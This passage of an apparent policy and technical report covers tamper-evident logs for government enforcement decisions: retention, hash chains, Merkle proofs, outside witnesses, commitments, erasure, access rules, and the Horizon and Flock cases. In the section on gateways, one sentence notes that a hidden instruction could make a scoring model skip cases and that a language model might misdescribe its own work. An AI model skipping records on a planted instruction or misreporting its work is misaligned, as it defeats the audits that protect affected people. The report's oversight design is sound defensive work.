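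Engineers are also writing an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* says the draft sets out common capabilities and requirements, with a shared information model for recording events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, while a companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, dates the international text to 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the German version of the European edition as a final draft.

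iTeh Standards gives June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition, which would leave less than six months before the AI Act's duties begin. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a date two weeks earlier for the companion. An agency buying software now should list the fields it wants in the contract instead of asking for compliance with an unfinished standard. Even a finished standard on how to log events will not necessarily make the agency record the cases that reviewers dropped.

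### How long the records need to last

Four American inquiries described earlier show how far back an auditor may need to look.

| Inquiry | Earliest events it covered | When it began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit of the Tea Party criteria | March 2010 | June 2012 | 2 years 3 months |
| Review of the Comey and McCabe tax audits | January 2018 | July 2022 | 4 years 6 months |
| NYCLU request for records of ICE's detention tool | January 2013 | July 2018 | 5 years 6 months |
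| Second audit of IRS criteria | February 2004 | August 2013 | 9 years 6 months |

If the IRS had deleted its records after six months, the 2022 review would have had nothing to rerun. The IRS stopped selecting returns for the second of the two draws in May 2021, 14 months before the newspaper report that prompted the review. With the same six-month limit, ICE would have deleted its records from June 2017, when the tool stopped recommending release, long before the NYCLU asked for them.

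Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, an EU body that enforces parts of the AI Act, can fine companies it supervises for up to five years after an infringement. That is ten times the minimum time that logs must be kept. The Office can order a company to preserve documents, but the company may already have deleted the most useful ones.

A designer can work out a better retention period from the political calendar. A government that targets its critics is unlikely to investigate itself, so the inquiry may have to wait for its successor. The period should therefore cover five years for a full term in office, one year for the new government to start an inquiry, and two years before the old government took office, so the auditor can compare how the agency treated the same critics then. This gives eight years for case entries, scores, input values and overrides. That would have covered the first three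 inquiries in the table, but if the government won re-election, the records could still be deleted before an inquiry began.

The fourth inquiry was mainly about old keyword lists. Rules, code, seeds and change history contain little personal data, so an agency can keep them for decades with few privacy concerns.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. On the earlier assumptions, eight years of entries for a register of 100,000 organisations, including every value the model received, would take up 416 gigabytes and cost about $8 a month to store.

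### The case for deleting sooner

Privacy is a much better reason to limit retention. An eight-year log of everyone an agency considered would mostly contain records of people it had no reason to pursue. The log could leak, and a future government could search it for people to harass. Article 20 of the police data directive requires that, by default, police process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits both how much data they process and how long they store it. The AI Act's six-month minimum also does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

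Whether eight years is lawful depends on why the agency keeps the log. If the only purpose is to choose this year's inspections, keeping last year's low scores is hard to justify. But Article 25 recognises checking the lawfulness of processing as a separate purpose, and the log is needed for that until complaints and inquiries have had time to arrive. An agency should therefore state the audit purpose and the retention period when it creates the log, and ban the use of old entries to select anyone. The audit purpose will be much less convincing if the agency first mentions it after a privacy regulator has asked why it still has the data.

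The usual compromise is to anonymise old data, but an auditor needs names to find out how many of the low scorers were critics. Replacing names with codes works better, provided that someone outside the agency holds the key linking codes to names.

The agency could also keep every entry for three years, then delete all but a random 5 per cent of the low-scoring cases it did not pursue. In the earlier example, that would cut the entries from 100,000 to about 10,000, though a critic who complained after the deletion would have fewer cases to compare with their own. Software should delete the entries on a fixed timetable and stop automatically once a complaint or inquiry begins, because officials who chose the dates could time deletions to destroy particular records.

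The auditor's labels for who is a critic need stricter limits than the log, because they record people's politics. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers use sensitive data such as political opinions to detect bias in AI systems, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including anonymised data, would not work. They must not give anyone else access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. An agency could use this exception to label critics and test its own system for bias against them, but it could not share those labels with an outside auditor, who would have to create new ones under a separate legal power.

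## Showing that the log is unaltered and complete

A decision log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can write or edit it. The entries should come from the infrastructure around the system that selects cases, never from that system or the officials it serves. Engineers can do this with a gateway, a small program that sits between the scoring model and the agency's other software. It passes each case's data to the model, passes the score back, and copies both to the log. If the model kept its own records, a fault or a hidden instruction might cause it to skip a case, and a language model might describe its own work wrongly.

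Human decisions need the same treatment. When a reviewer removes a charity from the inspection list, the case-management software should send an entry to a separate logging service and save the change only after the service confirms it has stored the entry. Neither the reviewer nor the engineers who maintain the model should have a password for that service. If the service breaks down, some inspections will start a few hours late, which is better than a few hours of unrecorded selections. An agency that sometimes has to act at once, such as to freeze an account before the money disappears, can allow late entries as long as the software marks them as late.

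Somebody still has to run the logging service, though, and an administrator can usually change anything in it.

### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 2000. The Post Office held subpostmasters, who ran the branches under contract, responsible for shortfalls that Horizon showed in their accounts, and some faced dismissal or prosecution. A group of them sued, arguing that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls.

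In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge largely agreed, finding that staff at Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent (Fraser, 2019). A Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it. The two sides had argued about this for years, although the Post Office had accepted it before the trial, according to an internal board paper.

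Nobody could establish how Fujitsu's staff had used these powers. The company kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off. Staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, roughly once every working day, but there is very little detail about what they did with it. The whole support team held that role for many years, although Fujitsu's internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to have it. Staff also used forms to document changes to branch data, but issued a substantial share of them after the event. The person who requested a change was often the person responsible for monitoring it.

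Fraser found that remote changes had sometimes affected branch accounts. He did not find that anyone at Fujitsu had set out to frame a subpostmaster, and many of the faults were ordinary software bugs. But the records were so poor that an honest engineer would have found it as hard to prove their own innocence as a subpostmaster did.

Horizon also had a much better record, a write-once audit store that held every keystroke from the branches. Software could add and read data there but not change them. In disputes, the Post Office often ignored this store and tended to rely on a more convenient management database. In October 2012 that database showed that a subpostmaster in Lepton had cancelled a customer's £76.09 payment for a phone bill. He paid the money but denied cancelling anything, and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit store showed that he was right. Fujitsu charged the Post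 Office for audit data above an annual allowance, which may have discouraged some requests.

Even the audit store had gaps and duplicate entries. Write-once software also can't stop an administrator with full access and a key to the server room from replacing the disk. It is safer to assume that whoever runs the log may be dishonest and to design the log so that outsiders can detect any change.

### Hashes and hash chains

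A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common standard, always produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a risk score in the file gives a completely different hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) relies on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Someone who keeps only a file's hash can therefore check years later whether the file has changed.

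If every Post Office branch had kept a hash of its own accounts each evening, a subpostmaster could have shown the next morning whether anyone had altered them overnight. The hash would not have helped if a bug had already recorded the wrong figure that day, because it would have matched that figure.

Engineers link log entries in a hash chain to avoid keeping a separate hash for every entry. The software hashes the first entry, then hashes the result together with the second entry, and so on. The latest hash depends on every entry and on their order. If someone deletes the third entry, all the later hashes change.

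Haber and Stornetta designed such a chain for a time-stamping service that its customers might not trust. Each numbered certificate contained details of the one before it, and the service told each customer who came next. Anyone who doubted a certificate could ask the next customer to produce theirs, then the customer after that. A dishonest service would have to prepare a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

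Chains are slow to check because an auditor can't skip intermediate entries. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving that a randomly chosen entry belongs to a chain of 80 million would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their own design, based on a Merkle tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

### An eight-entry Merkle tree

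In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, is left. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose each entry has a two-digit hash. The software combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. Entries 1 and 2 have the hashes 14 and 52, and 3 × 14 + 7 × 52 = 406, so the pair's hash is 06.

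| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 14, 52, 37, 80, 65, 29, 91, 46 |
| Pairs | 06, 71, 98, 95 |
| Groups of four | 15, 59 |
| Root | 58 |

Suppose an auditor has the root and a copy of entry 3, and wants to check whether that entry is in the log. The agency supplies three hashes: 80 (entry 4), 06 (the first pair) and 59 (the second group of four). The auditor hashes entry 3 to get 37, combines 37 with 80 to get 71, combines 06 with 71 to get 15, and combines 15 with 59 to get 58. This matches the root, so entry 3 is in the log. Cryptographers call the three supplied hashes an inclusion proof.

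If an official changes the score in entry 3 so that its hash becomes 38, the pair's hash becomes 74, the group's becomes 36 and the root becomes 21. The official could hide the change under this simple formula by replacing entry 4 with one whose hash is 51, which brings the pair's hash back to 71, but nobody knows how to find such a replacement with SHA-256.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need 3 hashes, and a million need 20, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A regulator that scores 100,000 organisations every week makes 5.2 million entries a year, which brings the proof to 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. Building the tree is also fast. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second using one core of a 2009 processor, so it could have added the regulator's weekly scores in about a minute.

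#### Showing that a later log extends an earlier one

An auditor who returns after a month also needs to know that the agency has only added entries. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday. The first four hashed to 15 and the next two to 98, and combining these gave Monday's root, 31. On Tuesday the agency added two entries and the root became 58. To show that the first six are unchanged, the agency supplies a consistency proof, which consists of the hashes 15, 98 and 95. The auditor combines 15 with 98 to get Monday's root, then combines 98 with 95 to get 59, and 15 with 59 to get Tuesday's root.

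If someone had altered entry 3 overnight, the first group's hash would have changed from 15 to 36. The agency could not then find one hash that produced both days' roots, because Monday's requires 15 and Tuesday's requires 36.

#### Showing that a search result is complete

An agency asked for every override could leave out the awkward ones, and each entry it did hand over would still pass an inclusion proof. To make such omissions detectable, Crosby and Wallach attach a flag to each entry of the chosen kind, and to every pair and group that contains one, and include the flags in the hashes.

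Suppose entries 3 and 6 are the only overrides. The agency hands them over with the hashes and flags for entries 4 and 5, the pair 1–2 and the pair 7–8. The auditor can see that none of the other entries has an override flag, without reading them. The same method works for the highest score in a group or for a range of dates, but designers have to choose which kinds of search the log will support when they create it.

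### Outside witnesses

All these proofs depend on the auditor having the right root. An administrator who alters entry 3 can also rebuild the tree and present 21 as the root. If nobody outside the agency has kept the old root, no evidence of the change will remain.

One remedy is to publish the root where nobody can withdraw it. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes photographs of Haber with Surety's current hash in a copy of the New York Times. A forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library that kept it to replace an old hash.

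An agency could also keep two logs. A critic's lawyer might see one showing that a random draw selected her client, while the inspector general sees another that omits the case. Each log would pass every test on its own, so somebody has to compare the root the lawyer received with the one the inspector general received.

Witnesses can do this with very little work. Every evening, the agency sends each witness the new root and a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root and keeps a copy. The witnesses receive only hashes, so the agency doesn't have to trust them with anyone's tax or police records.

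Suppose the five witnesses are a court registry, the national audit office, a university, a newspaper and an opposition party. If a root needs three signatures, one dishonest witness could get two conflicting logs approved by signing both, because two of the other witnesses could sign one log and two the other without noticing the deception. If it needs four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both logs. But two witnesses could then stop the log by refusing to sign, so the rules should let the agency continue its work while recording who refused and why.

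#### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested public system of this kind is Certificate Transparency. When someone visits a bank's website, their browser checks a certificate from a company that vouches for websites' identities. If such a company makes a mistake or is hacked, it could give an impostor a certificate for the bank's address. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, so the bank can look for any it never requested. The major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging.

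The original design dates from 2013 and has become expensive. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, was spending nearly a million dollars a year on its logs. It planned to stop adding to its old logs in November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only logs of a newer type, Static CT, which publish the tree as ordinary files instead of answering each query from a database. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* puts the cost of running the first of these at about $10,000 a year. In late 2025, Chrome's team proposed dropping its requirement for a log of the old type, as DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Discussion*.

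An enforcement agency can publish the roots of its log, though it can't publish the entries as Certificate Transparency does. It also needs someone outside the agency to hold an encrypted copy of the entries, because a root is useless without them. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, announced that the certificate company would switch off a batch of old logs within days. Filippo Valsorda, who designed Static CT, replied asking for the few that an outside archive had not yet copied. An agency that closed a log after a change of government might not get such a request unless it had already arranged for an archive.

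### Publishing a commitment before acting

A witness can show that an entry has not changed since a given date, but an auditor may also need to know that the agency settled its rules and choices before it acted. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explained how to prove this kind of timing. To show that a document existed before a certain time, its owner must use it to cause an event that others can observe. To show that it was created after a certain time, the owner must include something in it that nobody could have predicted before then.

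The agency can create the observable event by publishing a hash of the document, a simple form of cryptographic commitment. If the agency later substitutes a different document, the new document's hash won't match the published one. The hash reveals nothing useful about the document unless the contents are short or predictable enough to guess. If a seed is a number below a billion, for example, anyone can hash every possibility until one matches. The agency should therefore add a salt, a long random string, before hashing, and keep the salt secret until it reveals the seed.

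Suppose a regulator wants to draw 300 organisations at random and keep the seed secret until the inspections are over.

| When | What the regulator publishes | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A hash of the selection rules, code and cut-offs | Rewriting a rule to justify a selection |
| Monday | A hash of the candidate list, in order | Adding or removing records to change who gets which random number |
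| Monday | A salted hash of a secret number | Replacing the secret number after the draw |
| Saturday | Nothing new: the national lottery supplies the unpredictable part | Testing seeds in private until a chosen name comes up |
| Sunday | A salted hash of the 300 selected names | Adding a critic later and claiming that the draw selected her |
| After the inspections | The secret number and the salts, to the auditor | Refusing to show how the draw worked |

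The regulator hashes the secret number together with the lottery numbers to get the final seed. Outsiders can't work out the seed without the secret number, and officials can't choose it because they don't control the lottery. If the IRS had done this when it cut its random audit samples, it would not have had to defend undocumented seeds.

Commitments are less useful for a ranking that involves no chance, because officials can try ten cut-offs in private, see whom each one selects, and publish a hash of the one they prefer. They could also publish hashes of several lists and later reveal only the convenient one. The commitments therefore need consecutive numbers, and the auditor should insist on opening all of them.

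### Erasing personal data without breaking the log

A log that nobody can alter seems incompatible with a person's right to have data erased. If the agency deletes an old entry, the remaining entries no longer produce the root hash that witnesses signed.

The agency can avoid this by keeping the data outside the tree. For each entry, it stores the personal data and a random salt in an ordinary database, and puts only the salted hash in the log. When the data must be deleted, the agency deletes the salt too. The hash stays in the log, so every proof still works, but nobody can tell whose data it came from.

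Without a salt, anyone with the log could recover the tax numbers that the agency claimed to have erased, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes. Each entry needs its own salt, because the agency can't delete a shared one while other entries still depend on it. The case number should go into the salted hash too, since leaving it readable would let somebody link the entry to the person through another file.

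The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, describes similar methods for blockchains (shared ledgers made of linked hashes) in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines strongly discourage storing personal data as plain text in the ledger. An organisation can instead store a keyed hash or a commitment there and keep the data elsewhere. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a ledger that a single body controls, as an agency's log would usually be, but the EDPB suggests that the safeguards could still be useful.

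The legal position after deletion is less clear. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the EDPB guidelines treat a salted hash as personal data. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* (2026), guidance is still needed on when hashing might amount to effective anonymisation. Before building the log, an agency should therefore ask its privacy regulator what may remain after deletion.

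Erasure also gives a corrupt official a lawful-looking way to destroy evidence. Suppose reviewers spared 60 allies of the government, and an official later erases the data on all 60, citing privacy. The log would still contain 60 hashes, but an auditor could not tell that they belonged to allies. The agency should require a second body to approve each erasure, and should log the erasure as a new entry with the date, the person responsible and the legal ground. For routine deletions, the agency can give every entry an expiry date and use Crosby and Wallach's flags to prove that it deleted nothing before that date.

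### Actions that never reached the log

None of these methods can reveal an action that was never logged. Crosby and Wallach's guarantee covers an event only once someone has correctly inserted it, and they recognise that insiders may want to act without leaving a record. If an official telephones an inspector and asks for a visit to a critic, the log will pass every test in this section even though it contains no record of the visit. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log to find such actions.

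#### Unbroken numbering

Haber and Stornetta describe a scientist's notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks, so that a missing page is obvious. An agency can number its notices, inspection forms and bank orders in the same way. If the last notice in March was number 5,000 and the last in April was 5,600, the log should account for all 600, including those that staff spoiled or cancelled. If notice 5,217 is missing, the auditor can ask who had it.

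Each type of document must have only one numbered series, because an office with its own series could hide a second one. Numbering does not help detect an official who types a letter on unnumbered headed paper, or an inspector who turns up without papers.

#### A log receipt on every notice

The person who receives a notice is well placed to check whether the log has an entry for it. Each notice can include a receipt with the entry's number, the root that the witnesses signed and an inclusion proof. Even with 23 hashes in the proof, the receipt would fit in a printed QR code. The recipient or a lawyer could check it with free software that the agency does not control.

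The entry should include a hash of the notice, or an official could copy a genuine receipt from one notice to another. If internal details such as the risk score have a separate salted hash, the recipient can check the notice without seeing them.

Certificate Transparency logs of the original type issued a receipt immediately, with a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Aas reports that important logs failed to do so several times. The newer logs add the certificate first and then issue a receipt with its position. An enforcement agency should likewise wait for the witnesses to sign the evening's root before issuing a receipt, and send the notice the next day.

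A legislature could also make a notice unenforceable without a valid receipt, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. Banks could then refuse an unlogged order to hand over a customer's money, which would be a stronger safeguard than relying on the customer to check for a receipt. But a receipt proves only that an entry exists. An official can still log an improper case, though the entry will have a date and a name on it. People who never get a notice, such as those under surveillance, will have no receipt to check.

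#### Matching the log against other people's records

Many enforcement actions leave records that the agency doesn't control. Courts keep filings, banks keep the levies they receive (orders to hand over customers' money), and ombudsmen keep complaints. Horizon compared some of its transactions with the records of banks and other outside organisations, largely automatically. A mismatch showed that something was wrong but not whose record was at fault, so an auditor should check the documents behind each mismatch.

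The agency's other records can also help reveal actions missing from the log. For example, an inspector who made an unlogged visit may have claimed the train fare. Records of outgoing email are less reliable because officials can use another account. The auditor should therefore ask people who received notices by email for their copies.

Suppose an auditor collects 400 enforcement actions from outside records, 30 of them against critics, and finds that 20 of the 400 have no entry in the log. Of the 20 missing actions, 12 were against critics, so the log omits 40 per cent of the actions against critics and 2.2 per cent of the rest. If the gaps had fallen at random, one or two would have involved critics, and the chance of 12 or more is less than one in a billion. An auditor who checked only the overall missing rate of 5 per cent might attribute the gaps to ordinary carelessness.

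The auditor still has to consider how the 400 actions came to light. Critics may be more likely to complain, and complaints may uncover unlogged actions more often than other sources do. If so, critics would have a higher missing rate even if officials had left out everyone's cases equally often. To test this, the auditor can split the actions by source.

| Where the auditor found the action | Against critics | Missing from the log | Against others | Missing from the log |
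|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | 10 | 1 (10%) | 210 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Bank levies | 8 | 3 (38%) | 112 | 2 (1.8%) |
| Complaints | 12 | 8 (67%) | 48 | 5 (10%) |
| Total | 30 | 12 (40%) | 370 | 8 (2.2%) |

The difference between sources explains very little of the gap between critics and other people. Complaints turn up more unlogged actions for both groups, and critics rely on complaints more. But if critics' actions had gone missing at the same rate as other people's from the same source, only one or two would have been missing.

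There could still be an innocent explanation. All 12 cases may have come from one office that was still using paper, or from joint operations that the police logged instead. Some organisations may have changed their names, causing the auditor to miss their entries. With only 20 missing entries, the auditor can examine every file and interview the staff involved.

The matches also give a rough estimate of how many actions are missing from the log in total. Suppose the log contains 90 actions against critics and 1,810 against others. The auditor found entries for 18 of the 30 outside actions against critics, or 60 per cent. If the log is equally incomplete for actions the auditor doesn't know about, there were about 150 against critics, of which 60 are missing. The same calculation for others gives about 1,850, of which 40 are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way,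 by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

That estimate is accurate only if its assumption holds. An official who keeps an action out of the log will probably try to keep it out of court too, so the true number of missing cases could be higher. If most of the outside evidence comes from complaints about unlogged visits, the true number could be lower.

Even if all 400 actions had matched, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 1 per cent of such actions were missing from the log. Because only 30 of the actions checked were against critics, up to about 10 per cent of actions against critics could still be missing. The auditor should therefore look especially hard for actions against critics, by contacting their lawyers and organisations directly, and should look just as hard for actions against a comparison group.

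Auditors should get the latest root from the witnesses before they tell the agency which outside records they have collected. If officials then add the 12 missing cases, the new entries will come after that root, so the auditors can tell that they were added later.

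## Deciding who may read the log

A complete and unaltered log doesn't help a critic if only the agency that targeted her can read it. But making the log public would expose thousands of people whom the agency considered but took no action against. Each reader should therefore see only what their role requires, and no single official should be able to block every reader's access.

| Reader | What they should see | How a government bent on targeting could block them |
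|---|---|---|
| Internal inspector | Every entry, with names, free-text reasons and the rules in force | Dismiss the inspector, leave the post empty or close the inspector's computer account |
| Independent regulator | The same, for the agencies it supervises | Appoint a loyalist, cut the budget or move the system outside its remit |
| Court | The claimant's entry and those of comparators, under seal if necessary | Claim secrecy, or drop the case before a ruling |
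| Legislature, including the opposition | Rules, counts and overrides, with named cases in closed session | Use its majority to vote down requests, or answer them slowly |
| Affected person | Her own entry, including how she entered the pool, her score and the reasons | Keep the investigation formally open for years |
| Researchers | Entries with codes instead of names, in a secure room | Approve only friendly projects |
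| Public | Counts at each stage, retired rules and the log's root hashes | Publish late, or change the categories so that nobody can compare years |

A court can order disclosure, but after *Armstrong* an American claimant may need evidence of how similar cases were treated before she can see the records that contain it. A legislature could solve this by giving anyone who has faced enforcement action the right to see the log entries for the 50 cases ranked closest to their own, with codes in place of names. The log already stores each case's rank, so the agency could produce these entries in seconds.

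For legislatures, it matters which members can demand the log. US tax law lets the chairs of Congress's tax committees demand individual tax returns. The chairs come from the majority party, so the opposition lacks this power when the president's party controls both chambers. Germany's constitution obliges its parliament, the Bundestag, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. A similar rule for decision logs would let an opposition read them while in the minority. The rule would also need a deadline, because the Senate committee that asked about Quiet Skies in August 2024 was still asking seven months later.

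### Inspectors whom the government can dismiss

An inspector general works inside the agency, knows its systems and can read its files without a court order. That makes the inspector the most useful reader of a log, but also the easiest for a government to remove.

On 24 January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. An inspector who was reading a decision log would have lost access to it the same day.

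Eight of the inspectors general fired by Trump sued. The Inspector General Act requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice of a dismissal and a substantive reason specific to the case. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had violated the Act, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that losing 30 days in the job "is not irreparable harm". She added that Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. She postponed deciding whether they were entitled to anything else until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission.

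The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) reversed the lower court on 29 June 2026. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) explain in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* that the Court held that the president must have the power to remove his "subordinates". They say it is still disputed whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, from removal. Under an 1886 precedent, Congress can do so when it lets department heads appoint these officers, and a district judge followed that precedent in 2026 in the case of a dismissed finance chief at the federal disaster agency.

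None of these decisions settles the legal position of inspectors general. The 1886 precedent may not help the eight who sued, because the president appoints inspectors at major departments, with the Senate's consent. A duty to give notice and reasons restricts the president less than a ban on dismissal, so it might survive *Slaughter*. The duty would be useful even if it can't save anyone's job, because an inspector with a month's warning can finish copying the evidence and tell Congress what is in it.

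The ruling also changes who counts as an independent reader in the United States. Baker and colleagues report that the board that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants has stopped calling itself independent, because the president can now remove its members at will. A designer there should assume that a federal commission answers to the executive, even if Congress established it as independent.

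### Copies held outside the executive

If a government can dismiss any reader it employs, somebody it doesn't employ needs a copy of the log before a dispute begins. The logging service should automatically send a copy every night, perhaps to a court registry or to an audit office that answers to the legislature. The log's outside witnesses can't fill this role because they hold only hashes.

The copy should be encrypted so that the body storing it can't read it alone. One way is to split the decryption key among five holders, such as a court, the national audit office, the privacy regulator, the bar association and a nominee of the opposition. Any three can rebuild the key, while two together learn nothing about it.

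Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, described how to do this in 1979 using school algebra. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each holder one point on it. The first holder gets the value at 1, which is 12, the second gets the value at 2, which is 23, and the third gets the value at 3, which is 40. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so these holders can work back to its value at zero: 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. With only two points, a curve could pass through any value at zero. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

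With five holders and a threshold of three, a government would have to control three holders to open the log and search it for opponents. It would also need three to keep an auditor out. Raising the threshold to four would make misuse harder, but any two holders could then block an inquiry. A government that appoints the heads of several of these bodies may control more shares than it appears to.

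Once a year, the holders should open the copy for a randomly chosen day and compare it with the root that the witnesses signed. Otherwise, they might learn only during a scandal that the agency had been sending them empty files.

### The Flock licence-plate logs

Flock Safety, an American company, operates about 120,000 cameras that photograph passing cars and record their plates. Police can search these records, often across thousands of other agencies' cameras. The system does not score anyone, but its search logs show what outsiders can learn when a log is widely shared, and how easily someone can cut off their access.

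The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests. Nineteen agencies ran searches that coincided with the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 searches related to protests for several causes. Police in Beaumont, Texas, looked up two vehicles across 1,774 camera networks and gave the reason as "KINGS DAY PROTEST".

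EFF accepts that some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, and a few were meant to protect protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that somebody planned to harm people at protests. Border Patrol searched seven times for a driver who had raised his middle finger at its vehicles and had allegedly pulled in front of one, forcing it to brake hard. Prosecutors later charged him. An auditor would want to know whether agents search as persistently for drivers who cut them off without making the gesture.

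The findings show that police watched protests, but not that they treated critics of the government differently. Showing that would require comparing these searches with searches around pro-government rallies, or around football matches with similar amounts of trouble. The number of protest searches could also be far higher than EFF's count, which included only searches whose stated reason revealed a link to a protest. About 20 per cent of the reasons were as vague as "investigation" or "suspect", and self-reported reasons are weak evidence anyway.

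#### How outsiders got the logs

EFF used public records requests to get the search logs. Flock gave each agency an organisation log of its own officers' searches and a network log of every search of its cameras, including searches by other agencies. A search across 1,774 networks should have left entries in about 1,774 network logs. To hide it, a police department would have had to persuade all those other agencies, many of them in states with strong disclosure laws, to refuse requests for their logs.

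Police forces also learned from these records who had accessed their data. An audit by Berkeley's police in July 2025 found that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two immigration enforcement agencies (City of Berkeley, 2026). The City of Mountain View, California, said in its *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) that its police had discovered federal access to its data through their own audit. A public records request and news coverage about the same problem came during the audit.

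But the logs also exposed people. Some police departments released them without removing the licence plates, and a campaign website, HaveIBeenFlocked, made the data searchable. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that the site claimed to cover more than 2.3 million plates, and that the releases revealed many active investigations. Flock told the site's web hosts that the material was an "immediate threat to public safety" and put officers in danger.

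#### What Flock removed

Colwell, a Flock executive, told police customers in an email on 9 December 2025 that network logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched for, vehicle descriptions or free-text reasons (Colwell, 2025, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*). The logs would keep the searching agency's name, the date, the type of offence and a number identifying the search. Colwell said the change would protect active investigations and officer safety.

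The email gave 31 January as the planned date for the change, but the campaign site's founder, Van Pelt, puts it earlier. In *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, he quotes an unnamed police department as saying that Flock removed names, plates and vehicle descriptions on 11 December. His later posts describe network logs that still contain short search reasons such as "invest", so some reasons may have survived. He also quotes Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, who had promised six months earlier that every search and its reason would be "preserved permanently" in the log of each agency whose cameras it covered.

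Flock had reason to restrict the details, because one careless release could reveal another department's murder inquiry. But its new rules hide them from the police who own the cameras as well as from the public. Berkeley's audit depended on reading what outside officers had typed. Now only the department that made the search keeps the full record, and that department has the most to hide if the search was improper.

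A code for each officer and each plate would have protected investigations while letting auditors see more. If one officer searched for the same plate 40 times, an auditor in another city would see the pattern without learning the officer's name or the plate number, and could ask for an explanation. An auditor can't see this pattern from a number that identifies only the search. The company would have to generate the codes with a secret key so that nobody could recover the plates by guessing.

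Open logs also affected what officers wrote. A police intelligence centre near Houston told them to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'*. An agency should therefore publish only coded reasons and reserve the free text for inspectors and courts, so that honest officers have less cause to be vague.

Most of the remaining checking is internal. In Lincoln, California, *Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026) reported to the police chief that a random sample of 15 searches had all been legitimate. Even if 5 per cent of searches had been improper, there was a 46 per cent chance that the sample would contain none of them. In East Palo Alto, *Monthly Flock audit* (Peardon, 2025) reported to the chief that an investigator had reviewed all 739 searches made in a month and found that every one complied with policy. Both results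 may be right, but in each case a member of the department was checking colleagues for the chief.

#### Entries that changed between downloads

*The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, by the campaigner van Pelt, makes the more serious accusation that past entries in the public search log from West Des Moines, Iowa, were changing. Van Pelt compared copies of the log downloaded on different days. On 23 March 2026 it showed two searches on the evening of 4 March, at 20:37 and 21:00. The next day both were gone, and the log instead showed two with different identification numbers, at 20:26 and 21:39. Between 2.6 and 7.1 per cent of the entries changed from one download to the next, and some disappeared and came back. He found a similar pattern in the log from a second police department, Johnston.

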